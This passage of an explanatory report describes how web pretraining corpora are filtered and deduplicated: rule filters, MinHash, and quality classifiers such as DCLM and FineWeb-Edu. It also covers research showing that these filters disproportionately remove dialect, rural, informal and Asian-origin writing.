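| Stop words | At least two | Picture captions, word lists |

The last column is based on the wording of the rules. Published pipeline reports do not seem to give separate removal rates for verse, dialogue or captions, so we can't tell how much of each the rules remove. Parmar and colleagues classified the pages in more than 90 Common Crawl releases and found very little conversational text even before filtering. Home pages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the pages.

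Favoring prose could also reduce the amount of dialect in a corpus, because people often write in dialect in lyrics, dialogue and short informal posts.

A rule's harshness can depend on how developers apply it. *Dolma*'s version of the punctuation rule drops a page if the rule would remove more than half its lines. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of machine-generated websites, found that this discards many valid texts only because their pages contain menus and footers. The study kept the rule for cleaning up lines but stopped using it to reject pages.

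Developers have found that the rules can remove a lot of technical writing. With the original limits, the rules kept only 32.6% of the pages in *CuraWeb*'s pool. The team then dropped five rules, lowered the minimum length to 25 words, relaxed the limits on symbols and letters, and exempted mathematics, science and code. The revised rules kept 87.3%. A model-based filter later removed about a third of those pages, so part of the selection moved from the rules to the model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection reports that the standard rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in Beam's final web collections for mathematics, code and science, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

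These teams were looking for lost technical text, which helps models do well on tests of reasoning and coding. They could have run the same check on plays, lyrics or dialect writing, but had less reason to, because such text hardly improves scores on standard tests.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

After filtering by rules, Olmo 3's pool still held 38.7 billion pages, most of them duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find because the software computes a short fingerprint of each page's text, and identical texts have identical fingerprints. Removing these copies reduced the pool to 12.8 billion pages.

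Near-copies are harder, because a changed date or footer gives a page a completely different fingerprint. Comparing every page with every other would take about 80 billion billion comparisons. Most pipelines avoid this with MinHash, a method that the computer scientist Andrei Broder published in 1997. In the version that Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, used for a Turkish corpus, it works like this:

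1. The program lists every run of five consecutive words on a page. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together.
2. A hash function, which turns any text into an effectively random number, gives each run a number. The program keeps only the smallest number for each page.
3. The program repeats this with 112 different hash functions, so 112 numbers now represent each page, whatever its length.
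4. It divides the 112 numbers into 14 bands of 8. Two pages become a suspected pair if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band.
5. It groups linked pages into clusters and keeps one page from each.

The method works because the chance that two pages have the same smallest number is exactly *s*. Every run in the two pages is equally likely to receive the smallest number overall, and the pages' smallest numbers match only if both pages contain that run.

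All 8 numbers in a band therefore agree with probability s⁸, and a band fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸. All 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

For Olmo 3's web pages, Ettinger and colleagues used 26 bands of 11 numbers, a slightly stricter setting, and built their runs from tokens instead of words.

| Similarity *s* | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of a match, 26 bands of 11 |
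|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word page alters 5 of its 96 five-word runs. The two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.90, so the program will almost certainly match them.

Errors are most likely when short texts share a lot of standard wording. Suppose two different 200-word posts appear with the same 800 words of menus and legal notices, which the text extractor failed to remove. Their similarity is about 0.67, and the program has a 43% chance of treating them as duplicates. Clustering can add to the problem, because a page that resembles two others will link them even if those two have little in common.

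Some teams therefore check the suspected pairs. For most clusters, Ettinger and colleagues calculated the true similarity of every pair before deleting anything. This stage cut Olmo 3's pool from 12.8 to 9.8 billion pages. A final step deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, about 80 words, but kept at least one copy of each. It removed 14% of the remaining text but few whole pages.

Developers also have to decide which copy to keep. The Olmo 3 team kept the most recent. Parmar and colleagues got better results by giving priority to older sources, with an average test score of 60.5%, compared with 58.9% when they gave priority to newer ones. The choice can also mislead auditors who identify groups by web address. If a community's website and a large aggregator carry the same article and only the aggregator's copy survives, these auditors will record a loss for the community, although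 the text is still in the corpus.

Newer methods look for pages with the same meaning even if their wording differs. The *CuraWeb* team used one to find sets of near-identical pages, such as tax calculators for different places. Specialist texts can also look like duplicates because they share so much vocabulary. Even among pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.99, 37.5% were false matches, and a more cautious voting scheme reduced this only to 28%.

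### Does removing duplicates change any group's share?

Deduplication changes the balance between languages. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024), which describes a corpus for European languages, reports that deduplication removed 31.5% of the English documents and 67.1% of the Bulgarian ones. That left 68.5% of the English and 32.9% of the Bulgarian, so Bulgarian's size relative to English fell by about half. Languages with less text generally lost a larger proportion of it.

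Bulgarian did not necessarily lose more distinct text, since its crawl may have contained more copies. In the tests for *FineWeb2* (2025), Hugging Face's multilingual successor to FineWeb, deduplication usually improved the trained models, but the benefit varied widely between languages and did not depend on how much text a language had.

No study seems to have measured how deduplicating text affects dialects or demographic groups within a language. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), which helped to establish the practice, states that it addresses over-represented text but not under-representation.

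The nearest evidence concerns images. *FairDeDup* (2024) examined SemDeDup, a method that removes images with similar content, on photographs labelled by gender, skin tone and age. SemDeDup shifted the collection towards the majority groups, and a modified version that accounts for group membership partly reversed this shift. The result may not carry over to MinHash, which compares exact wording, not meaning.

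For text, removing duplicates could increase or decrease a group's share of the corpus. Removing copies of syndicated news and corporate boilerplate would raise the share of text from people who publish a text only once. But a community whose pages repeat the same prayers, songs or legal formulas could lose unique text along with the duplicates.

### Shared software and inherited limits

Developers rarely have to write the code for these steps from scratch. Hugging Face publishes datatrove, the software behind FineWeb, and NVIDIA publishes NeMo Curator. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project by academic and industry researchers to compare ways of building corpora, also released its code. The Allen Institute released its code for Olmo 3, including its deduplication program, Duplodocus.

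Open code lets outsiders rerun a pipeline and count what each step discards. It also spreads the same limits across corpora. Olmo 3's rules closely follow DCLM's, and both *MAP-Neo* and Parmar and colleagues use Gopher's limits of at least 50 words and an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. A kind of writing that fails one of these rules may therefore be missing from many corpora, and combining them would not restore it.

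## How does a machine score the quality of a page?

A rule can detect that a page is too short or repeats itself, but not that it is uninformative or badly written, so developers use quality classifiers for that. The main designs differ in their standard of good text, which may be a reference corpus, the word patterns of Wikipedia, or the grades that a much larger model gives to a sample of pages.

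### Likeness to a reference corpus

OpenAI built an influential early filter of this kind for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on the model, describes a simple statistical classifier trained to tell two sets of text apart. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit. The negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The classifier combined a page's word counts into a score between 0 and 1, and pages that resembled the positive examples scored near 1.

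Pages were labelled by their source, without anyone judging them individually. A page counted as a positive example if it came from WebText and a negative one if it came from the crawl, regardless of how carefully written or dull it was.

OpenAI did not use a fixed threshold. For each page, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. In the software that OpenAI used, the chance of drawing a number above x is (1 + x)^−α, where α sets the strictness. A page with score *s* therefore survives with probability

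P(keep) = (2 − s)^−α

OpenAI set α to 9 to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText. A page that scores 1 is always kept, while a page that scores 0.9 has a 42% chance of being kept and one that scores 0.5 has a 2.6% chance. Even a page that scores 0 has a 1 in 512 chance, because OpenAI wanted the corpus to include some text unlike the reference corpus.

*The Pile* (2021) adopted this rule but set α to 3, which kept 24% of the crawl. A value of 9 would have kept 6%. The team chose 3 because it yielded the amount of text they needed, not because they judged that bad text begins there.

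Later work changed the positive examples. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the DCLM project, reports that the best classifier was a version of fastText, the program that many pipelines use to identify languages. This version learned from words and pairs of words in 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 negative examples, which were random web pages.

Half the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a machine-generated collection of instructions and answers. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each question with its highest-voted answer and kept the pair only if the answer scored at least 5 and the question had at least three comments. Reddit users therefore helped select the examples, as they had for GPT-2's corpus.

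To compare sets of positive examples, the team trained a separate classifier on each, used it to filter the same pool, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the filtered data. The Core score averages results on 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects with four options per question, so guessing yields 25%.

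| Positive examples | Share of pages kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |

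Several of the MMLU scores are close to chance, so the Core column is more informative. The questions and answers scored 3.5 points higher than the mixture that imitated GPT-3's reference corpus, and the strictest cut-off worked best. Good text came to mean text that resembles a clear answer to a question, because that definition produced the highest test scores. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use in selecting good training text.

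DCLM keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages. This is harsher on unusual writing than GPT-3's random rule. If all of a small group's pages score just below the threshold, DCLM drops them all, whereas a random rule would keep some.

### Predictability under a model of Wikipedia

The second design needs no negative examples. A team at Facebook trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and measured how well it predicted each web page. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, used perplexity as the measure. Suppose that a page has N tokens and that, just before each one, the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of P₁, P₂ and so on. Then

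perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(−1/N)

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50, as if the model had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time. A low perplexity means the page reads much like the text the model learned from.

One unfamiliar word can sharply raise the perplexity of a short passage. If the probabilities of four tokens are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10. Replacing the third token with a slang term that has a probability of 0.00002 raises the perplexity to 100, even if the other three probabilities stay the same. In practice the fourth would probably fall too, because the model uses each token to predict the next.

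The CCNet model predicts each token from the four before it, using the frequencies of such sequences in Wikipedia. Wenzek and colleagues trained one for each of 48 languages. They sorted each language's pages by perplexity and split them into three equal parts, called the head, middle and tail. They set separate cut-offs for each language because the spread of scores varied, probably with the size of each Wikipedia. The English model, for instance, was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one.

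The score separated more useful text from less useful text. The team used each third to train word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and tested them on analogies. In English, vectors trained on the head scored 77.9%, compared with 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail.

News and well-written pages tended to land in the head, and lists of keywords had high perplexity. But the tail also held valid text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and jargon-filled posts on specialist forums. Wenzek and colleagues therefore attached the score to each page but did not use it to delete any. Others have been less cautious. Parmar and colleagues at NVIDIA, for example, removed pages according to their perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia and books.

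### Grades from a large language model

A large language model can follow written instructions about what to look for, but running one over a whole crawl would cost too much. In the third design, called distillation, a large model grades a sample and a small model learns to imitate its grades. FineWeb-Edu is the best-known open example. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built it as follows:

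1. Llama 3 70B Instruct, a large model from Meta, graded 460,000 random pages from one 2024 crawl for their educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its content, processed the same pages.
3. A linear regression learned to predict the grade from those numbers. The team used 410,000 pages to train it and 50,000 to test it.
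4. The resulting scorer ran over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. The team rounded each score to a whole number and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

The written prompt asks whether a page could be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". Llama adds one point for each criterion that the page meets:

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on educational topics, even among advertisements |
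| Second | Some material pertinent to education, though it may be superficial or disorganised |
| Third | Coherent text that suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula |
| Fourth | Clear, consistent writing of great use at school level, much like a textbook chapter |
| Fifth | Outstanding and easy to follow, with detailed reasoning and nothing irrelevant |

The model also has to justify its grade in up to 100 words. The team tried several formats, and adding up points worked best. They specified school-level knowledge so that the grader would not favour highly technical pages, such as research abstracts.

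These criteria mix a page's subject, difficulty and style. An excellent film review would earn few points because it teaches nothing from the curriculum, and a knowledgeable but rambling post about photosynthesis could lose points for poor organisation. The final score does not show which reason applied.

The threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. The team rounded the scores, so a page needed only 2.5 to pass. They chose this threshold because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge and reasoning tests and performance on other tests, such as HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions.

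The small model reproduces the large one's scores imperfectly. On the 50,000 test pages, it achieved an F1 score of 82%. This measure combines the share of the pages it kept that Llama had scored 3 or higher with the share of all such pages that it kept. If these two shares were equal, Llama would have scored 18% of the kept pages below 3. The embedding model also handles at most 512 tokens at a time, about 390 English words, so the score of a long page may depend on its opening.

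Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 hours of work on NVIDIA's H100 processors, which is modest by the standards of the field. Developers still use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. According to *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, JD.com had a model with 32 billion parameters grade each sample of its computer code ten times and took the lowest grade. It then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to predict these grades.

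### Combining classifiers and rewriting pages

Two filters that both improve models can select very different pages. In the NVIDIA paper *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers over the same crawl. Together, the classifiers rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but only 10.1% of those pages passed both. The DCLM classifier rejected 78% of FineWeb-Edu's selections, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier rejected 84% of DCLM's.

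Models trained on the two selections nevertheless performed about equally well, averaging 59.0% and 58.4% on ten tests. If both classifiers were imperfectly measuring a single property called quality, their selections would probably overlap much more. The similar scores also suggest that developers have some freedom to choose which pages they keep without greatly changing average test scores.

NVIDIA responded by combining classifiers. It left out FineWeb-Edu's because of the licence on Llama's output, and trained two similar ones on grades that other large models had given to the same 460,000 pages. The DCLM classifier was the third. The procedure had four steps:

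1. Each classifier ranked all the pages, and the program cut the ranking into 20 buckets, numbered 0 to 19, with about 5% of the pages in each.
2. Each page received the highest of its three bucket numbers.
3. To find out how useful a bucket was, the team took a model that had completed 70% of its training, trained it on another 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from that bucket, and averaged its results on nine tests.
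4. The team used these results to group the buckets into five levels, from low to high.

Because only a page's highest score counts, it needs a good score from just one of the three classifiers. The top bucket would have held 5% of the pages if the classifiers had agreed completely, and 15% if their choices had not overlapped at all. It held 12.6% of the tokens, which again suggests that the classifiers disagreed widely. In a test on 13 crawls, the combined classifiers rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9–14% for each classifier alone, and the resulting model did slightly better than those trained on any single classifier's choices.

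Su and colleagues also found that the fixed rules and a perplexity filter had removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. When they exempted high-scoring pages from these filters, the model's MMLU score rose from 54.1% to 57.5%, while its average on the other tests barely changed.

NVIDIA also rewrote pages with a 12-billion-parameter language model. The model turned low-scoring pages into Wikipedia-style prose to remove errors and clutter, and turned high-scoring pages into several new forms, including summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. NVIDIA did this because repeating the same text in training helps less after about four passes, while rewritten versions give a model something new to learn from. The finished corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten text.

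Rewriting the low-scoring pages raised the average test score from 52.5% to 54.0%, although the MMLU score fell by about a point. Replacing half the repeats of high-scoring pages with rewritten versions raised the average from 55.8% to 56.7%. The team did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate or faithful to the original, and suggested that misinformation might explain the small losses on some tests.

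Rewriting a page keeps much of its information but replaces its wording. If the page was written in dialect, the rewritten version would still cover the same subject, but it would no longer show how the author's community writes. JD.com has since used the same method to turn web pages into questions and answers.

### How much do the filters improve a model?

Developers accept these filters because the gains are large and easy to reproduce. Two teams tested the filters by training pairs of models that differed only in whether a classifier had filtered their text. The unfiltered text had already passed the rules and duplicate removal.

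| Classifier | Size of model | Test | Without classifier | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 6.9 billion parameters | MMLU | 25.5% | 38.3% |
| DCLM | 6.9 billion parameters | Core | 39.7 | 44.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.7 billion parameters | MMLU | 33% | 37% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.7 billion parameters | ARC (school science) | 46% | 57% |

The two teams' MMLU results are not comparable because the teams used different test software and trained for different lengths of time. Within the DCLM pair, filtering took the model from guessing to real knowledge of the subjects. But the size of the gain depended on other settings. When Li and colleagues had the model learn in smaller steps, the filter raised MMLU only from 25.4% to 29.2%.

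Filtering also reduces the computing needed for training. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the corpus behind MAP-Neo, needed about 300 billion to reach that score.

Test questions copied into the training data do not appear to explain the gain from a filter that favours questions and answers. When Li and colleagues removed the passages that matched MMLU questions and trained the model again, its score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. In another experiment, they added Wikipedia, books, research papers and other hand-picked sources to the filtered web text. This lowered the Core score from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same additions had helped less strictly filtered corpora.

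Other ways of selecting pages were less successful than the DCLM classifier. In tests with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, the classifier achieved a Core score of 30.2, compared with 29.0 for perplexity filtering and 28.6 for asking a language model directly whether each page was suitable for training. The score was 27.5 with no such filter, and it fell to 26.1 when pages were selected from sites that rank highly in the web's network of links.

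The gains come with losses elsewhere. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has relatively more pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and fewer on business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted research papers better than the one trained on FineWeb, with a perplexity of 23.4 compared with 32.3, but it predicted Reddit posts worse, with a perplexity of 29.9 compared with 23.8.

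### How much text should a filter keep?

DCLM and FineWeb-Edu each discard around 90% of the text that reaches their classifiers, and the evidence is mixed on whether this is too strict. In the DCLM comparison, keeping 10% worked better than keeping 15% or 20%, but those models trained on only 138 billion tokens. Su and colleagues argue that a developer who wants to train on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat such a small selection many times. Their less selective corpus has four times as much unique text as DCLM and matched it on MMLU. A model they trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from that corpus, scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for a Llama model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens.

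Recent results for other languages conflict. In German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that several passes over a small, high-scoring selection consistently beat one pass over a larger, less filtered one. By contrast, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares filters and finds that keeping 56% of the text gave the best results, while keeping only 10–20% did worse with every classifier tested. The best cut-off probably depends on the classifier, the amount of text available and the length of training. When results are this close or inconsistent, a stricter threshold is harder to justify if it also removes a kind of writing that some people would miss.

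### What happens when only the style changes?

FineWeb-Edu's prompt is about educational value, but a classifier may pick up on features that tend to accompany it. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this by changing the style of pages while trying to keep their content fixed. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

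They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two NVIDIA trained for Nemotron-CC. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly admitted at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, grades from Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NVIDIA, grades from Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

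The paper's abstract gives the share of reversed decisions for FineWeb-Edu as about 7%, but its results section gives 6% and reports over 7% for one of NVIDIA's classifiers. The 6% figure is more specific and probably correct.

FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text. If roughly the same share of these 100,000 pages passed in their original form, the six per cent that passed only after restyling would have increased the total by more than half.

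Some pages' scores changed much more than the average. A first-person review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52, while the rewritten version, which describes what "a user" did and tasted, scored 2.76. FineWeb-Edu would round that up to 3 and keep the rewrite, although it contains no more information about tea than the original. A post inviting readers to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a classroom exercise on binary code, which already read like teaching material, barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

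Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb pages into 26 domains, took 20,000 from each, and found that rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in every domain. In books and literature, three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored close to the original median or higher. The original scores also differed widely between domains, so a single threshold removes far more of some domains than of others. Science was among the highest, as one would expect from a classifier that gives high scores to school subjects.

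Part of the increase may be legitimate, because the prompt awards points for coherence and clear writing, and tidying up a muddled page makes it easier to learn from. The rewriting model may also have made mistakes or left things out, a limitation noted in the paper, so the content may have changed slightly. Neither explanation works well for the tea review, which was already clear.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether the fault lay in the small classifier or in the grades it had learned from by asking master's students to grade 100 pages by the same written criteria, with three students for each page. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a newer version of the model that had labelled FineWeb-Edu's sample. The large model's overly high grades therefore seem to explain some of the problem. But the researchers picked these pages from those whose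 scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be much smaller. Grades from three students per page are also not an authoritative measure of educational value.

The paper warns that someone who wants to plant propaganda in a training corpus could improve its chances by formatting it like an encyclopedia article. The same sensitivity to style penalises honest writers who know their subject but write as they speak.

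### What does classifier filtering improve?

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) shows that a classifier does not work by finding more text like the reference corpus, although developers often describe it that way. Their description implies that they would train on the reference corpus itself if it were large enough.

Researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from a large web corpus, using several reference sets. Stricter selection generally raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a test of simpler school science questions. If the filter worked by imitating the reference set, the models should also have become steadily better at predicting that set's text. For every reference set except ARC-Easy itself, their predictions improved at first and then got worse. For two of the sets, models trained on the strictest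 selections predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

The explanation lies in what the classifier calculates. Let p_ref be the probability of finding a given page in the reference set and p_crawl the probability of finding it in the crawl. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the page a score of

s = p_ref / (p_ref + p_crawl)

A page's score depends only on the ratio of its probability under the reference set to its probability under the crawl. A page with a value of 4 for each, in some suitable unit, scores 0.5. A page with a value of 1 for the reference set and 0.1 for the crawl scores 0.91, although it is only a quarter as typical of the reference set. The classifier thus gives higher scores to pages that are unlike the crawl, as well as to pages that are like the reference set.

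A strict threshold therefore favours the part of the reference set that least resembles ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing a reference set into ten parts according to the classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, the models kept improving on the top-scoring part and got much worse on the bottom one. The top-scoring part was also the most similar to the test questions, which explains why the test results improved.

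A filtered corpus can therefore be better for training than its own reference set. To test this, the team used one filter to build a reference set large enough to train on, then used that set as the reference for a second filter and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on the reference set.

The ratio can be a problem for fairness because a way of writing that is rare on the web still gets a low score if it is even rarer in the reference set. Informal dialect writing could easily be scarce in the crawl and almost absent from textbooks and encyclopedias, in which case it would score badly.

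The team then asked whether the scores measure quality more generally. They counted text as higher quality if training on it makes a model better even at predicting lower-quality text. When they damaged some documents by shuffling the tokens, models trained on less damaged mixtures usually did better on the more damaged ones too. Text selected by classifier scores did not show this pattern, since training on high-scoring pages did not speed up learning on low-scoring ones. The team concluded that classifier filtering should be seen only as a way to align a model better with the tests.

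This weakens one possible defence of strict filtering, that clean, standard prose teaches a model everything the discarded text would have, only faster. The experiments used small models and relied mainly on ARC-Easy, so the pattern might differ in larger models. Even so, they give no reason to expect a model to handle informal writing better because it was trained on less of it.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that ranks pages directly by their similarity to benchmark questions. A fastText classifier trained to recognise the top 10% of that ranking then scores the rest of the corpus. Developers who use this method don't need a theory of good writing, but kinds of writing that benchmarks don't cover are unlikely to score highly.

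## Whose English do quality filters remove?

A quality classifier scores pages without data on who wrote them. To find out whose writing it discards, researchers have to run it on text whose authors they can place in some group. They have used articles from US high-school newspapers, websites whose owners describe themselves, and documents that a program labels as African American Language (AAL). Classifiers give some groups' writing lower scores than others', often by a small margin. But developers often keep only the top-scoring tenth of pages, and that threshold can turn a small gap in average scores into a large gap in retention rates.

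### Wealthier and more urban places score higher

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. They trained the copy on 240 million words each of positive and negative examples, and it classified 91.7% of new texts correctly.

They then scored 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high schools published online between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers suit this purpose because the writers are of similar age and cover similar events, and each school's address links its paper to census data on the area. The team averaged the scores for each school and ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant, on the 968 schools with usable data. On a scale from 0 to 100, it found these differences:

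| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| 14 percentage points more of the county's population is urban | 1 point |
| 17 percentage points more of local adults have a degree | 1 point |
| Local homes cost twice as much | 1 point |
| The school has four times as many students | 1 point |
| The school is public, not private | 1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, but several tend to occur together. For example, one school might have 2,000 students and be in a fully urban county, where 70% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 250 students and be in a fully rural county, where 15% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression implies that the first school's newspaper would score about 15 points higher.

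Under OpenAI's random rule, where scores run from 0 to 1, a page that scores 0.29 is about 5% less likely to be kept than one that scores 0.30, and a page that scores 0.15 is slightly less than half as likely to be kept as the one that scores 0.30. These figures only illustrate the effect on a school's newspaper, because the scores of individual articles vary widely around the school's average.

The factors in the regression explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample includes only schools that used one particular website template, which probably leaves out the poorest and richest schools. The postcode data also describe neighbourhoods rather than the individual students who wrote the articles.

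An article's subject affected its score much more than its school's location did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The comparison of schools did not control for subject, so rural papers may have scored lower partly because their students wrote less about national politics.

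### Does the score match any other standard of quality?

The geographical gap would be easier to defend if the filter selected accurate or well-written text. In one of three checks of this, Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores.

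They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored about 69 points lower than essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

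Finally, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. The prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

A filter can improve a model without detecting truth or literary merit, and OpenAI did not design this one to detect either. But the results rule out quality, in the everyday sense, as a reason for dropping the rural newspapers. Gururangan and colleagues argue that every such filter reflects a language ideology, the sociolinguists' term for unspoken beliefs about which language is proper.

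Here, the standard of quality comes from the reference corpus. The team examined OpenWebText, an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI used, and found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* supplied the most. A classifier trained on these examples learns to recognise professional British and American journalism. School papers from large, wealthy suburbs are more likely to resemble that journalism than other school papers are.

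### Some quality filters act as topic filters

School newspapers are a narrow kind of writing. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers much more of the web, using 10.3 million websites that have a page about their creator. Software identified each site's main topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, the country it mentioned most and, for individuals, the roles they gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "mother".

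The team then took another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it. Four were classifiers that differed only in their reference corpus. The others were four language detectors, the Gopher rules and a filter based on perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia.

The filters score pages on different scales, so Lucy and colleagues compared them at two standard thresholds. One kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, and the other removed only the bottom 10%. If a classifier treated all topics and occupations alike, every figure in this table would be 10%.

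| Reference corpus | Topic kept most | Topic removed most | Occupation kept most | Occupation removed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Property sales, 20% | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
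| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and repairs, 22% | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

These differences closely follow the reference corpora. Reddit has many users who work with computers, and the classifier trained on its links kept 35% of data scientists' pages. The Wikipedia classifier kept a third of sopranos' pages and removed about a fifth of those by people who called themselves "mama" or "momma". When home inspectors' pages are removed, the corpus loses both the subject and the way people in that trade write about it, even though the inspectors' identity is not the reason for the low scores.

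Occupations with less prestige lost more pages, but the relationship was weak. Correlations for the four classifiers were between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige explains at most about 5% of the variation between occupations. Salary was not significantly related to any of these four classifiers' scores.

The pages a filter removes depend on its scoring method as well as its reference corpus. The Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia perplexity filter ranked topics differently, with a correlation of 0.38. The perplexity filter kept the most pages about law (24%) and removed the most about fashion (also 24%).

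The Gopher rules, which use fixed limits, removed 47% of fashion pages but only 19% of legal ones. The most common reason was that a page was too short. Lucy and colleagues looked at 20 pages from the topics that lost the most and found product names and specifications from sites that probably relied on pictures. Some of these pages would have been little use for training a text model.

All ten filters treated individuals' pages at least as well as organisations' pages, and most treated them better. The team had expected organisations to score higher because they can pay for editing. With GPT-3's mixture as the reference corpus and the strict threshold, the classifier kept about 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. Individuals also scored higher within most topics under every scored filter except the one based on pages that Wikipedia cites.

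### English pages from Asia

Regional differences in page removal come mainly from language detectors. CLD2, the detector used for the Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of this gap, since 29% of Eastern Asian sites fell into one low-scoring topic, industrial equipment. When Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic, length and type of creator, all four detectors still gave Asian pages lower scores than pages from any other continent.

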